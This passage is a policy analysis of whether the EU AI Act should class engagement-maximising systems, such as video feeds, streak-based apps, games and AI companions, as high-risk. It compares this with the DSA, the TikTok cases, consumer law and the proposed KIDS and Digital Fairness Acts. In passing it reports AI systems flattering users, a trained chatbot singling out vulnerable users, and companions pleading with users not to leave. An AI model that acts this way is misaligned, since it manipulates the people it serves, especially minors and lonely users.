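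Benchimol has a commercial interest, and some of his evidence is weak. He says people who maintain longer streaks are more likely to increase their daily steps, but keen walkers may be better at keeping streaks. The general objection is still sound, because trials of games and rewards have shown benefits for both learning and exercise. A high-risk label would not ban these features, but a small developer might remove a helpful personalised reminder to avoid the paperwork.

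Benchimol wants regulators to consider an app's effects on well-being, but he mainly distinguishes designs by intent, asking whether they lead users towards dependency or progress. Intent is hard to use as a test because every company would claim good intentions. The training target is easier to check, so an exemption could cover a walking app that trains its reminders to increase steps but not one that trains them to increase app openings.

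Under this test, the fitness app would be exempt but the language app would not, because the language app's target is daily openings. It could qualify by switching its target to completed lessons, as in Duolingo's published system, or to how many words learners remember a month later. Encouraging that switch would be a benefit of the law. But the exemption would need some check on quality, because an app could meet a target for completed lessons by making lessons trivially short.

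### Narrower entries

Rauh and colleagues recommend high-risk status for AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential". They mention the Article 7 criteria, but the reasons they give, psychological vulnerability and documented harm, cover only some of them. The word "potential" also makes the category too broad, because people can become attached to general assistants not designed as friends. An entry for AI that a provider offers as a friend, partner or confidant would fit the Act better, because it would depend on the system's intended purpose. Replika's provider, for example, offers a "romantic partner or mentor" in its app-store description.

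A provider might avoid such an entry by calling its product entertainment. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act*, a commentary on Character.AI, points out that entertainment chatbots usually escape high-risk status today. But relabelling would be costly for a company whose customers want companionship, and the company would also have to change its marketing.

The entry would still not cover people who use a general assistant as a friend. It would also treat a simple text companion the same as one with a voice, an avatar and a detailed memory. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes stricter duties for more immersive companions, but regulators would need a way to measure immersion.

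An entry for games could combine technique with age by covering AI that adjusts the odds, price or timing of paid random rewards for players under 18. It would leave out streaks, difficulty settings and games for adults. Stanciuc reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban loot boxes for minors. If the Act became law, the entry would be largely redundant.

Feeds are harder to deal with. A high-risk entry for AI that ranks content for minors to increase the time they spend on the platform would leave out the language app and most fitness apps. But platforms could still rename the objective, and authorities would need to know which users were minors.

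### Nannini's four-factor test

A graded test is an alternative to drawing a single line. Nannini worries that the Act treats helpful and harmful personalisation alike, and suggests that courts consider four factors:

- Decisional weight is how far a recommendation determines the outcome. Software that decides which job applications a recruiter sees has much more weight than a list of suggested university courses.
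- Reversibility is how easily people can undo the result. A listener can skip a song, but a refused loan may affect someone for years.
- Transparency is whether users can understand how the system chooses, and can see and correct what it has inferred about them.
- User agency is whether users can adjust the recommendations, ignore them or choose an alternative that is not personalised.

A system that scored badly on several factors would presumably be high-risk, but a good score on one factor could offset a bad score on another. In Nannini's examples, a university course recommender might not pose a significant risk if students can understand it and browse the full catalogue. Software that filters job applications would be high-risk. News recommenders might or might not be, depending on whether users have options such as a chronological feed. Two platforms with the same model could therefore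 be classified differently, which would give companies a reason to offer users more control.

Nannini's summary table contains an error that could mislead regulators. Its column of risk indicators lists opaque algorithms under "low" and clear explanations under "high", and it also reverses the entries for user agency. Read literally, the table rates an opaque system as less risky than one that users can understand. His text makes clear that he means the opposite.

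The test also has a legal problem. Nannini wants courts to use it when interpreting Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but he misquotes Article 6 in two places. He quotes Article 6(2) as covering AI systems "falling within any of the areas" in Annex III. *Article 6* covers only systems "referred to in Annex III", and the annex lists particular uses within each area. A tool that merely suggests optional university courses might not be listed. A general news feed is not listed, so it needs no exemption.

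Nannini also misquotes the rule on profiling, writing that the exemption "shall not apply" to systems that profile people. Under the Act's stronger wording, a listed system that profiles people "shall always be considered to be high-risk". A court could not use the four factors to exempt such a system without contradicting the word "always". Nannini acknowledges that the rule is categorical and suggests that courts might interpret profiling more narrowly, but the Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law. Using the test for personalised systems would almost certainly require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

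If legislators adopted the test, they would have to adapt it for engagement, because it works best for individual decisions. A streak is easy to understand, ignore and switch off, so it could score as low-risk on all four factors even for someone who feels unable to stop. The test also has no separate factor for the user's vulnerability or the severity of the harm. An AI companion with clear settings and an honest explanation of its methods could score as low-risk even if a lonely 14-year-old was talking to it until three in the morning. Legislators could fill that gap by adding criteria (f) and (h) from Article 7.

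## What high-risk duties would change in an engagement system

Classing a video feed or an AI companion as high-risk would not by itself stop its provider from maximising engagement, because none of the high-risk duties forbids any training target. The duties require the provider to look for harm, reduce it, keep records and answer to an authority. Legislators wrote most of them for other problems. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus lists the risks they address as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, outside attacks and a lack of transparency. Most of these are ways a system can fail, but a feed can harm people while working as intended.

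### The duties one by one

| Duty | What the provider would do | Effect on the engagement objective |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, test for and reduce risks to health, safety and rights throughout the product's life | Direct, if a change of objective would reduce a risk |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Check the origin, quality and biases of the training data | Indirect, through the assumptions behind the data |
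| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Keep a technical file for authorities and record events automatically | The provider must disclose the objective but may keep it |
| Information to deployers (Article 13) | Write instructions that explain the system's purpose, limits and risks | None if the provider runs the system itself |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable staff to monitor, override and stop the system | Little, unless staff can reject a target |
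| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach and declare a suitable level of accuracy, and guard against errors and attacks | May reinforce it |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Show before release that the system meets the requirements | None of its own |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter the system in an EU database | A short public description of how the system works |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on the system in use | May reveal harm that the objective causes |
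| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Tell authorities about deaths and other serious harm | Only after the harm has happened |

Of the high-risk duties, risk management would bear most directly on the engagement objective. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider risks that arise when people use the system as intended, so a provider could not defend a harmful feed by saying that it worked correctly. Providers must also reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on other controls and information. A pop-up suggesting a break would therefore not be enough if a different training target would remove much of the risk. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, and a platform could argue that giving up its main source of revenue is not reasonable.

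The data duty in Article 10 is mainly about bias and errors, so an accurate, representative record of what keeps people awake could satisfy it. A more useful part of the article requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure. The feed's provider would have to state whether it treats a minute of watching as a sign of enjoyment, and an inspector could then compare that claim with surveys of users.

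The Act refers directly to a system's objective only in its requirements for the technical file, where Annex IV requires the provider to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for". Authorities could demand this file, but the public could not. The logging duty is more awkward for an AI companion, because detailed logs help investigators but may also contain a user's most private conversations.

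The duty to give deployers instructions would do little for people who use a feed at home, since the Act does not count them as deployers. If a company runs its own feed, it would both write and receive the instructions. The duty would matter more to a game studio that rents a personalisation engine, because the vendor would have to warn the studio about foreseeable risks, such as heavy spending by players with gambling problems.

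The monitoring duty would mainly change what companies look for in their data. Feed providers already log every swipe, but they would have to search those logs for signs of harm, such as repeated use after midnight or failed attempts to cut down.

Incident reporting would work better for the companion than for the feed. *Article 3* defines a serious incident to include one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, whether or not the system malfunctioned. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. If a user took their own life after a companion had encouraged self-harm, the provider would have to report the death as soon as it suspected a causal link. A feed might instead contribute to a year of poor sleep, which has no obvious date from which to count the 15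 days.

### A risk file for the 23:30 reminder

The language app probably does not belong on the high-risk list, but its late reminder is simple enough to show what a risk file would contain. In this invented case, the app has a million adult users, and a model sends each one a daily reminder at the hour most likely to bring them back.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A reminder at 23:30 draws tired users into the app, and they lose sleep |
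| Foreseeable misuse | Children sign up with a false age |
| Measure of harm | The share of users who lose at least 30 minutes of sleep on three or more nights a week, according to a morning diary |
| Limit set in advance | The model's timing may add no more than 1 percentage point to that share, even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance |
| Test | For four weeks, 10,000 volunteers get reminders at the hour the model chooses and another 10,000 get them at noon |
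| First result | 5.0% against 3.0%, a difference of 2.0 points (interval 1.5 to 2.5), so the design fails |
| Mitigation | The app sends nothing after 21:00 unless the user picks a later hour, and the model no longer counts later lessons as successes |
| Second result, with new volunteers | 3.4% against 3.0%, a difference of 0.4 points (interval −0.1 to 0.9), so the design passes |
| Remaining risk | About 4,000 extra users who regularly lose sleep, down from 20,000 |

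The mitigation changes the model's objective so that a lesson at midnight no longer counts towards it. Users would complete fewer lessons, and the file should record how many fewer. It should also cover children separately. The company could hardly run a trial that might make children lose sleep, but it could switch off evening reminders on accounts that probably belong to them.

The weak point is the limit of one percentage point, which the company chose. If it had allowed three points, the original reminder would have passed. Article 9 requires providers to set suitable metrics and thresholds before testing, and to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify how many users can lose sleep before the risk becomes unacceptable. The provider makes the first judgement, and an authority may never review it.

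The companion chatbot's provider could keep a similar file on goodbyes. It might measure how many users keep chatting after saying twice that they want to leave, then train the chatbot to accept the first goodbye. A feed would be harder to fix because no single clip causes the problem. Its provider would probably have to test whole ranking formulas against each other, including, for example, one that gives predicted watch time less weight after midnight.

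### Self-assessment

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider needs a notified body, which is an approved independent assessor, unless it has fully applied official standards. Until those standards exist, an AI companion that reads emotions from a user's voice would need an outside assessment, but a text companion listed under most other areas would not. Neither rule would cover a new ninth area for engagement, so legislators would have to choose one.

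The problem with self-assessment is that the company that profits from late sessions would choose how to measure harm, what limit to set and how to test for it. Even a well-meaning company can miss a harm it has no test for, as OpenAI did when a GPT-4o update made the model overly flattering.

Even so, a self-assessed file would give authorities more than they have now. An inspector could ask why the provider of a feed had not measured its effect on sleep, and a company that found serious harm but released the product anyway would have documented its own breach. This also gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for harm. Authorities could easily spot a missing chapter on children, but they would find it much harder to challenge a badly chosen questionnaire.

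Official standards that specified how to measure harm for each type of product would help most. None exist, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves guidance on the duties to later documents. The Commission could also use a delegated act to require outside assessment in more areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. Products aimed at children would be a sensible place to start.

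### Accuracy and oversight

Accuracy at predicting engagement does not protect users and can increase harm. A more accurate model sends fewer late reminders to people who ignore them and more to the people least able to resist. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly learned to single out vulnerable simulated users.

*Article 3* of the Act partly addresses this by defining performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The language app's purpose is to teach Spanish, so an authority could insist that the provider measure how much people learn, as well as how often they return. This would not help much with a video feed whose purpose is entertainment, because the provider would say that watch time measures that.

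The human oversight duty would be hard to meet at the scale of a large feed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it. That makes sense for software that ranks forty job applicants. But a feed that shows 200 clips a day to each of 100 million people makes about 230,000 choices a second, and if it scores 500 candidates for each choice, it makes more than 100 million predictions a second. Checking only the clips it shows, at five seconds each, would take about 3.5 million full-time reviewers.

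*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that oversight reduces risk. This seems too sweeping for a stop button, which can work even if the person pressing it does not understand the model. The objection is fairer when oversight relies on a person noticing a harmful pattern on a dashboard.

Under the Act, oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so people could oversee a feed's targets and releases instead of its individual clips. A named team would approve changes to the ranking weights, see figures on harm next to those on engagement, and be able to restore an earlier model or switch the feed to date order. The team would need real authority to refuse a release, even one that raised engagement.

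For an AI companion, reviewers could read samples of conversations flagged by an automated filter. This would catch more harm than reading no conversations, but users may not want a stranger to read what they told a virtual partner. The provider would therefore have to limit reviewers' access and explain it clearly to users.

### Constant experiments and substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The rule suits lifts and X-ray machines better than engagement systems such as X's feed and Meta's AI characters, which change all the time.

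CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how unclear the boundary is. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper. In one example, an HR department adjusts the scoring weights in recruitment software, which may shift the system's risks even though the code and training data are unchanged. Changing the weights in a feed is much the same. CERRE also lists training on new human feedback, rewriting system prompts and altering safety filters as changes that may affect compliance, and an AI companion's developers may make all three in a month.

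It is also unclear how high-risk duties would apply to A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. According to CERRE, such a test could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which might need a new assessment first. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of participants. This would be very slow for a platform that runs hundreds of small tests, though users might reasonably argue that platforms should already have been asking for their consent.

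Providers would do best to plan changes in advance, because for systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A feed's provider could declare that it will retrain the model every day and keep the weights within a stated range. It could also set limits on the objective, such as never rewarding use by under-18s after midnight. Adding predicted spending as a target would fall outside the plan and require a fresh assessment.

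Such a plan can be so broad that it permits everything. It can also miss gradual change. If each update may increase late-night use by up to 1%, ten updates that each add 0.9% would all pass, but together they would increase it by 9.4%. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last full assessment. CERRE similarly suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

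Frequent retraining also complicates investigations. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and might obscure the cause. A model that retrains every night changes anyway, so the provider would need to save old versions for anyone to work out what happened.

### The objection that a label would legitimise the business model

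Some critics would rather ban these practices than manage them. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat regard addictive design as inherently manipulative, and someone who shares that view could see a high-risk label as permission to keep using it. A provider that completes its assessment adds a CE marking, the conformity mark also found on toys and kettles. A companion app could present that mark to lonely teenagers as proof of safety, even if nobody outside the company had checked the product.

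The high-risk label might also make the bans harder to enforce. Incidental manipulation can be exempt from the ban if the company took precautions, and a company could present a long risk file as evidence that it did.

The AI Act's bans would still apply in full to an engagement system listed as high-risk. The documentation required for high-risk systems could also help an authority prove a breach, by showing that the company knew which users it was harming. Most engagement systems have no high-risk duties today, so adding some probably wouldn't make the business more respectable.

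The objection is strongest for practices that have no acceptable version, such as an AI companion pleading with a child not to log off. Legislators could explicitly ban those practices, as they did with AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, and still place duties on the rest of the product. The objection is much weaker for a video feed, which many adults want and which a company could rank in less harmful ways.

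### What compliance would cost

Opponents of a label worry about small firms. Estimates of the cost vary a great deal, partly because they cover different things.

- Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.
- When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.
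- A study for the Commission in the same year, led by the think tank CEPS, put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

ITIF's Center for Data Innovation concluded in 2021 that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 to comply. CEPS researchers replied that the largest part of this sum applied only to firms with no quality management system. That correction is fair, but a three-person AI companion start-up may well have no such system.

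At the top of Mills's range, compliance for one system would cost a start-up with annual revenue of €500,000 about 8% of that revenue. A platform with revenue of €50 billion could pay the same amount for each of fifty systems and spend 0.004%. Paperwork therefore burdens small firms most, but the cost of changing the product grows with the business. If a safer objective reduced revenue by 1%, the start-up would lose €5,000 and the platform €500 million. That potential loss may explain more of the large companies' opposition than the paperwork does.

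Lawmakers have already responded to the complaint about burdens. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form for technical documentation. Many small and medium-sized firms can also simplify parts of their quality management.

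Small companies would struggle to produce evidence even if the forms were simpler. If a start-up ran the reminder test on all its 2,000 users, the result would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so even a harmless reminder would usually fail the one-point limit. Small firms would need to be allowed to rely on designs that others had already tested, such as sending no reminders after 21:00. Exempting small makers of AI companions altogether would be a mistake, because a small team can build a product that seriously harms its users.

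### Enforcement and fines

The AI Office would supervise the feed on a very large platform, but the companion's supervisor would depend on who made its underlying model. If the same company or group built the companion and the model, the AI Office would supervise the companion. If a start-up built the companion on a rented model, a national authority would supervise it, so two nearly identical companions could have different supervisors.

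Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, order a company to preserve data, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

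For AI in very large platforms, the "first point of entry" would still be the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act. The AI Office could investigate afterwards. However, under recital 32 of the Omnibus, officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. A platform whose internal experiments had been revealed in a Digital Services Act case would have little reason to consent, so the AI Office might have to request the same documents again.

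The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* lists the maximums as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for the high-risk duties and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, whichever is higher in each case. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies in both cases. The lower figure now also applies to small mid-caps that breach the high-risk duties, but not to those that breach the bans.

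| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum for a prohibited practice | Maximum for breaching high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €20 million | €1.4 million | €600,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €3 million |
| Large platform | €10 billion | €700 million | €300 million |

The smaller fine might still deter companies more, because an authority can prove that a risk file is missing far more easily than it can prove manipulation and significant harm. But a company could decide to risk the fine if its objective is very profitable. If the large platform in the table would lose 4% of its revenue by changing its feed, keeping the old objective for another year would be worth €400 million, more than the maximum fine. The AI Office's power to order changes would then matter more. If the platform ignored the order, the Office could impose penalties of up to 5% of average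 daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day and €500 million over a year.

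## Whether other rules deal with engagement better

The case for listing engagement systems as high-risk depends partly on whether existing law leaves the risk in place. Criterion (k) of Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how far EU law already prevents or substantially reduces a risk. Only law in force counts under that criterion, but a legislator deciding whether to vote for a new entry would also look at two proposals from autumn 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which both mention addictive design.

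### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, has applied in full since February 2024. Most of its design rules apply to online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and show it to the public.

Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This sounds broad enough to cover an endless feed, but the second paragraph excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says legislators left that gap deliberately. The Commission has so far had more success against simple deceptive designs than against endless feeds. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick, which had once shown that X had verified the account holder's identity.

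Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines recommend adapting recommender systems and, as Galissaire notes, switching off by default features that can contribute to excessive use. The guidelines are not binding, and micro and small enterprises are exempt from the Article 28 duty.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, but that version can still aim to maximise engagement. A platform could comply while ranking clips by how long people in a country watch them on average and playing them without a break. Users also have to find the setting. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop undoing it when people reopened the apps. Bits of Freedom,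 a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

The most important rules on engagement are in Articles 34 and 35, which also apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The company must assess how its design and recommender systems could harm minors, public health or users' physical and mental well-being, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then reduce the risks, and Article 35 lists changing the recommender system as one way to do so. Recital 83 mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, so legislators had this problem in mind in 2022.

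For a very large platform, these duties already do much of what a high-risk label would do, and in some ways more. The platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, whereas providers assess themselves in most areas of Annex III. An auditor may be lenient with a client, but at least someone outside the company examines its compliance. The platform must also publish its risk assessments and audit reports with confidential parts removed, while only authorities can demand a high-risk system's technical file. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, which might eventually give them results from the kind of ranking experiments that outsiders have rarely been able to run.

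The DSA's drawback is its limited scope, since only one of the four composite products, the video feed, is clearly an online platform. A language app or a game is one only if it lets users publish things to each other. A conversation between one person and an AI companion is private, so the DSA generally does not apply to it, although it may apply to the part of a companion service where users share characters they have made.

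### The cases against TikTok

The Commission has brought two kinds of case against TikTok over engagement, and they went very differently.

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch, as Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires. TikTok suspended the rewards within days. It then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU for good, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case.

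The case about the main app has taken much longer. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that constantly "rewarding" users with new content can put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, enforcing breaks and adapting the recommender system.

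TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

Two more sets of preliminary findings followed. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that one set, in July, concerned the protection of minors. The other came on 6 November and concerned what the Commission calls rabbit holes. The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that this repetition can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable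 adults. No final decision on any of the three sets of findings was known by early December. TikTok could still change the Commission's mind or offer commitments to end the case.

The Digital Services Act's legal test is much easier to meet than the one for the AI Act's bans on manipulation, because the Commission does not have to identify an injured user or a distorted decision. Isola explains that the Commission alleges TikTok failed to assess the risks diligently and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. She adds that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

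In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) is less confident that one case can change the industry. She draws on Amnesty International's research, which documented how TikTok's feed could lead children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. She wants binding rules on design instead of quick fixes to a single app. Her worry is fair, because a duty to take "reasonable" measures lets each company argue about what is reasonable for its own product.

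Opponents of a high-risk label can point out that the Commission is already demanding changes to a feed's basic design, which none of the high-risk duties would expressly require. Supporters can point out that the case began 33 months ago, though a label would probably not be quicker for a very large platform, since the AI Office is part of the same Commission and would have to start from the platform's DSA risk assessments. The contrast with TikTok Lite suggests that speed depends more on what an authority has to prove. It is fairly simple to establish whether a company assessed a new feature before launch, but it can take years to establish whether its assessment of an old one was good enough. This favours duties that apply before release, whichever law imposes them.

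### Whether addictive design already breaches consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) applies to every business that deals with consumers, whatever its size and whether or not it uses AI. It therefore comes closest, of the laws in force, to covering all four composite products. Its general clause bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort, or are likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. It also bans misleading and aggressive practices, and its annex lists some that are always unfair.

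The argument that addictive design already breaches the directive has four steps. The language app's reminder at 23:30 can illustrate them.

1. The reminder is a commercial practice, because the company sends it to promote its own service.
2. Opening the app and carrying on is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision the directive protects. The Court of Justice reads that term broadly, and held in 2013 that it includes the decision to enter a shop.
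3. An honest company would not time reminders to reach people when they are too tired to refuse, so the company has failed to show professional diligence.
4. The timing appreciably impairs users' ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done.

The second step was once the most doubtful, because taking a free lesson at midnight is further from a purchase than walking into a shop. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission accepted that continuing to use a service can count. Sibony and colleagues describe the matching rule in the proposed Digital Fairness Act as clarifying how the existing directive has come to be interpreted. If they are right, the directive already protects the decision to keep scrolling.

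The fourth step is now the hardest. The AI Act's ban on manipulation uses very similar wording, so an authority would face the same difficulty in showing that a feed impaired a decision and was not merely attractive. But the authority would not have to show significant harm, the requirement that would defeat most cases under Article 5. It could also judge the practice by its likely effect on a vulnerable group, such as children, if the company could reasonably foresee that effect.

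Authorities have used consumer law against games more than against feeds. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, €1.1 million for pressing children to buy things and for countdown timers that misled them about how long items would be on sale. Epic disputed the findings. Sales pressure and misleading timers are easier to prove than a design's effect on a player's self-control. In January 2026 the Italian competition authority opened investigations into two Activision Blizzard mobile games, partly over designs that allegedly induced people to play for longer and spend more. This case is closer to engagement itself because it concerns time spent playing as well as purchases.

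Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but says such design has still spread because regulators must carry out a complex assessment each time to establish unfairness. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the consumer organisation BEUC cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. That figure includes minor irritations and does not measure addictive design. Even so, it suggests that seventeen years of a general ban had not deterred many companies.

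The Commission does not claim that the directive is enough. In its explanatory memorandum for the Digital Fairness Act, it calls the directive a "general safety net" that legislators conceived before the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. A review covering 2017 to 2023 found the directive and two related laws still relevant and necessary, but with gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affected consumers and businesses. The argument that addictive design is already illegal is plausible, and probably right for some designs. It is weaker as a reason not to list engagement systems, because criterion (k) is about how far the law prevents or reduces the risk in practice.

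### The KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and most public attention went to its age limits. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* explains that children under 15 could not open accounts on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms by themselves. Galissaire adds that those aged 13 and 14 could have a restricted "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, and that younger children generally could not have their own accounts.

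The rules on design matter more for engagement. Under Article 9, social media and video-sharing platforms could not design or run their services in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists the designs that the article identifies:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications that pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
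- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose a benefit

The last item describes a streak. The words "or likely" cover effects as well as intent, so a platform could not defend itself by saying that it never meant to keep children up. An authority also would not have to show significant harm or an impaired decision. The rule applies to features that involve no AI too, so a platform could not avoid it by replacing a learned reward with a lottery at fixed odds.

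Article 9 does not apply to the language app, and the mobile game would come under separate rules for online games in the same chapter. The chapter's duties apply unless the provider has established through an age check that a user is over 18, so an adult who had not proved their age would get the same protections as a child.

Article 14 would require providers of AI companions to avoid design features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that the article also covers general chatbots that minors can use, so it would still apply when a teenager treats an ordinary assistant as a friend. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the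 monitoring. Social networks and games could not switch a companion on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

This is close to a high-risk regime for children's companions. It would require an assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. Article 34(2) would also bring companions and chatbots under the AI Act's enforcement system, so they would have the same supervisors. If it became law, it would remove most of the argument for listing companions as high-risk to protect minors.

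Roeingh supports the aim but finds several problems in the text. The first is deciding where attachment becomes dependency. His example is a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, yet over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot rather than on other people. A ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old may react differently to the same design, and the provider has to predict these effects before anyone has used the product. A four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues can measure attachment in adults, but few ethics committees would approve a trial that tried to make children dependent.

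The second problem is that emotional warmth and constant agreement can result from how developers train a model, and Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly mention training. A supervisor could reply that a learned habit is still a "system behaviour". But under the article as Roeingh describes it, the provider would not have to tell the supervisor what it had trained the model to maximise. The provider of a high-risk system would have to state this in its technical file.

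The proposed limit on memory also creates a difficulty. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, because a companion that remembers a favourite song or last week's quarrel seems more like someone who knows the user. But a chatbot that forgets could miss that a child had talked about suicide the night before. The proposal makes an exception for safety, which helps, but the provider would have to keep and analyse a good deal of private conversation to know which parts mattered for safety. Most of that would be exactly the sensitive material that the rule is meant to stop chatbots from accumulating.

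Companies have asked for something narrower. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, which predates the proposal, supports age checks that preserve privacy, safety policies for under-18s, parental controls and safeguards against "manipulative and deceptive AI outputs". These safeguards concern what a chatbot writes, whereas Article 14 also concerns the relationship that a long series of acceptable messages can create. The audit of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that output rules would still catch a good deal, because a plea to stay can be spotted in a single message.

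The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, goes further than OpenAI. Its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) says existing EU law does not adequately address dangers to children such as emotional dependency and harmful replies in a crisis. The institute welcomes the single framework for companions and general chatbots, but wants independent verification of the protections. The same criticism applies to a high-risk label, because most providers under Annex III would also assess their own compliance.

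### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of new rules. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the new rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

Article 10 contains the general ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it applies to any business with an online interface, so it would cover the language app, the game and the companion. It comes with a blacklist of ten dark patterns, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to that list by delegated act.

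Domínguez de Olazábal gives the fullest account of Article 17, which deals with addictive features. The article treats autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies' main duty is to let people switch them off. The Commission considered making companies disable such features by default for everyone but rejected this, partly over concerns that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

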